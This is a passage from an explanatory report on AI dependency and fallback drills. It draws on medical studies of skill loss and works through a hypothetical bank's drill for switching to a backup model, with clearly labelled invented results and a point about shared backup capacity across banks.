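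The Norwegian trial is more like a withdrawal than the Polish study because its doctors lost the tool for good, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. A doctor who sometimes has help may search less carefully than one who knows they will have none. That could explain the different results, but neither study tested it. The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill among its seven inexperienced doctors, because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

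Both studies also concern a tool that monitors the work while a doctor does it. When an office gives a whole task to AI agents, its staff stop practising it, and new employees may never have learned it. Neither study shows how well those people would do the task without AI. A hospital or bank can find out by asking some of its staff to work without AI for a day, which also gives them practice.

### What a switching drill should measure

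A realistic fallback drill cuts off the usual model without warning the people who do the work, lasts at least a full working day, and uses a copy of the real system wherever a mistake could harm someone. Many organisations would instead test a fallback by sending it a question and checking that it replies, which would miss most of the problems above.

Suppose the imaginary bank tests how it would sort 400 software flaws a day without its usual model. It has approved a second provider and trained some of its staff to sort flaws by hand. Before the drill, it adds 20 flaws that experts have already identified as serious.

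| What the bank measures | Target set beforehand | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until staff notice the loss | 15 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time until correct ratings resume | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Known serious flaws that the substitute rates as serious | At least 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Flaws the substitute sorts in a day | 400 | 310 |
| Flaws one person sorts in an hour by hand | 6 | 4 |

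The second model was working within the four-hour target, but staff took 50 minutes to notice the loss of the first because the bank's software had replaced the error message with the previous day's ratings. A test that checked only the four-hour target would have missed this problem. Kim found hidden failures of this kind in 8% of real changes away from retired models, including a dog breed identification application that kept answering "Golden Retriever".

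The three serious flaws that the substitute missed matter more than its average score. The bank should repeat the test several times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary. Xu and Wu cite earlier research on smaller models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes. The bank also needs people to check some of the ratings. In Casey and colleagues' tests, the best automatic marker still accepted an estimated 38% of wrong answers to the company's own questions.

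The provider's limit on requests caused the shortfall of 90 flaws, and the bank can try to raise that limit in its contract. Sorting 400 flaws by hand at four an hour instead of six would take 100 hours, so the bank would need 13 people for the day instead of just over eight.

The drill should also include the return to the usual model. Staff need to check what the substitute did, give the original model a usable record of that work, and make sure no agent repeats a finished task. The bank then has to fix the problems and run the drill again, because experience alone may not help. Kim identified 85 projects that had been through at least two retirements, and they moved late 73% of the time, both at the first retirement and at later ones.

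A bank's own drill cannot show whether its backup provider could serve every client at once. Suppose 20 banks each arrange to send one unit of emergency work to developer B, which has only 8.75 spare units. Each bank could pass its own drill, but B would have to turn away more than half of the work if all 20 sent it together. Only a joint drill, or a regulator that adds up all the emergency contracts, would reveal the shortfall.
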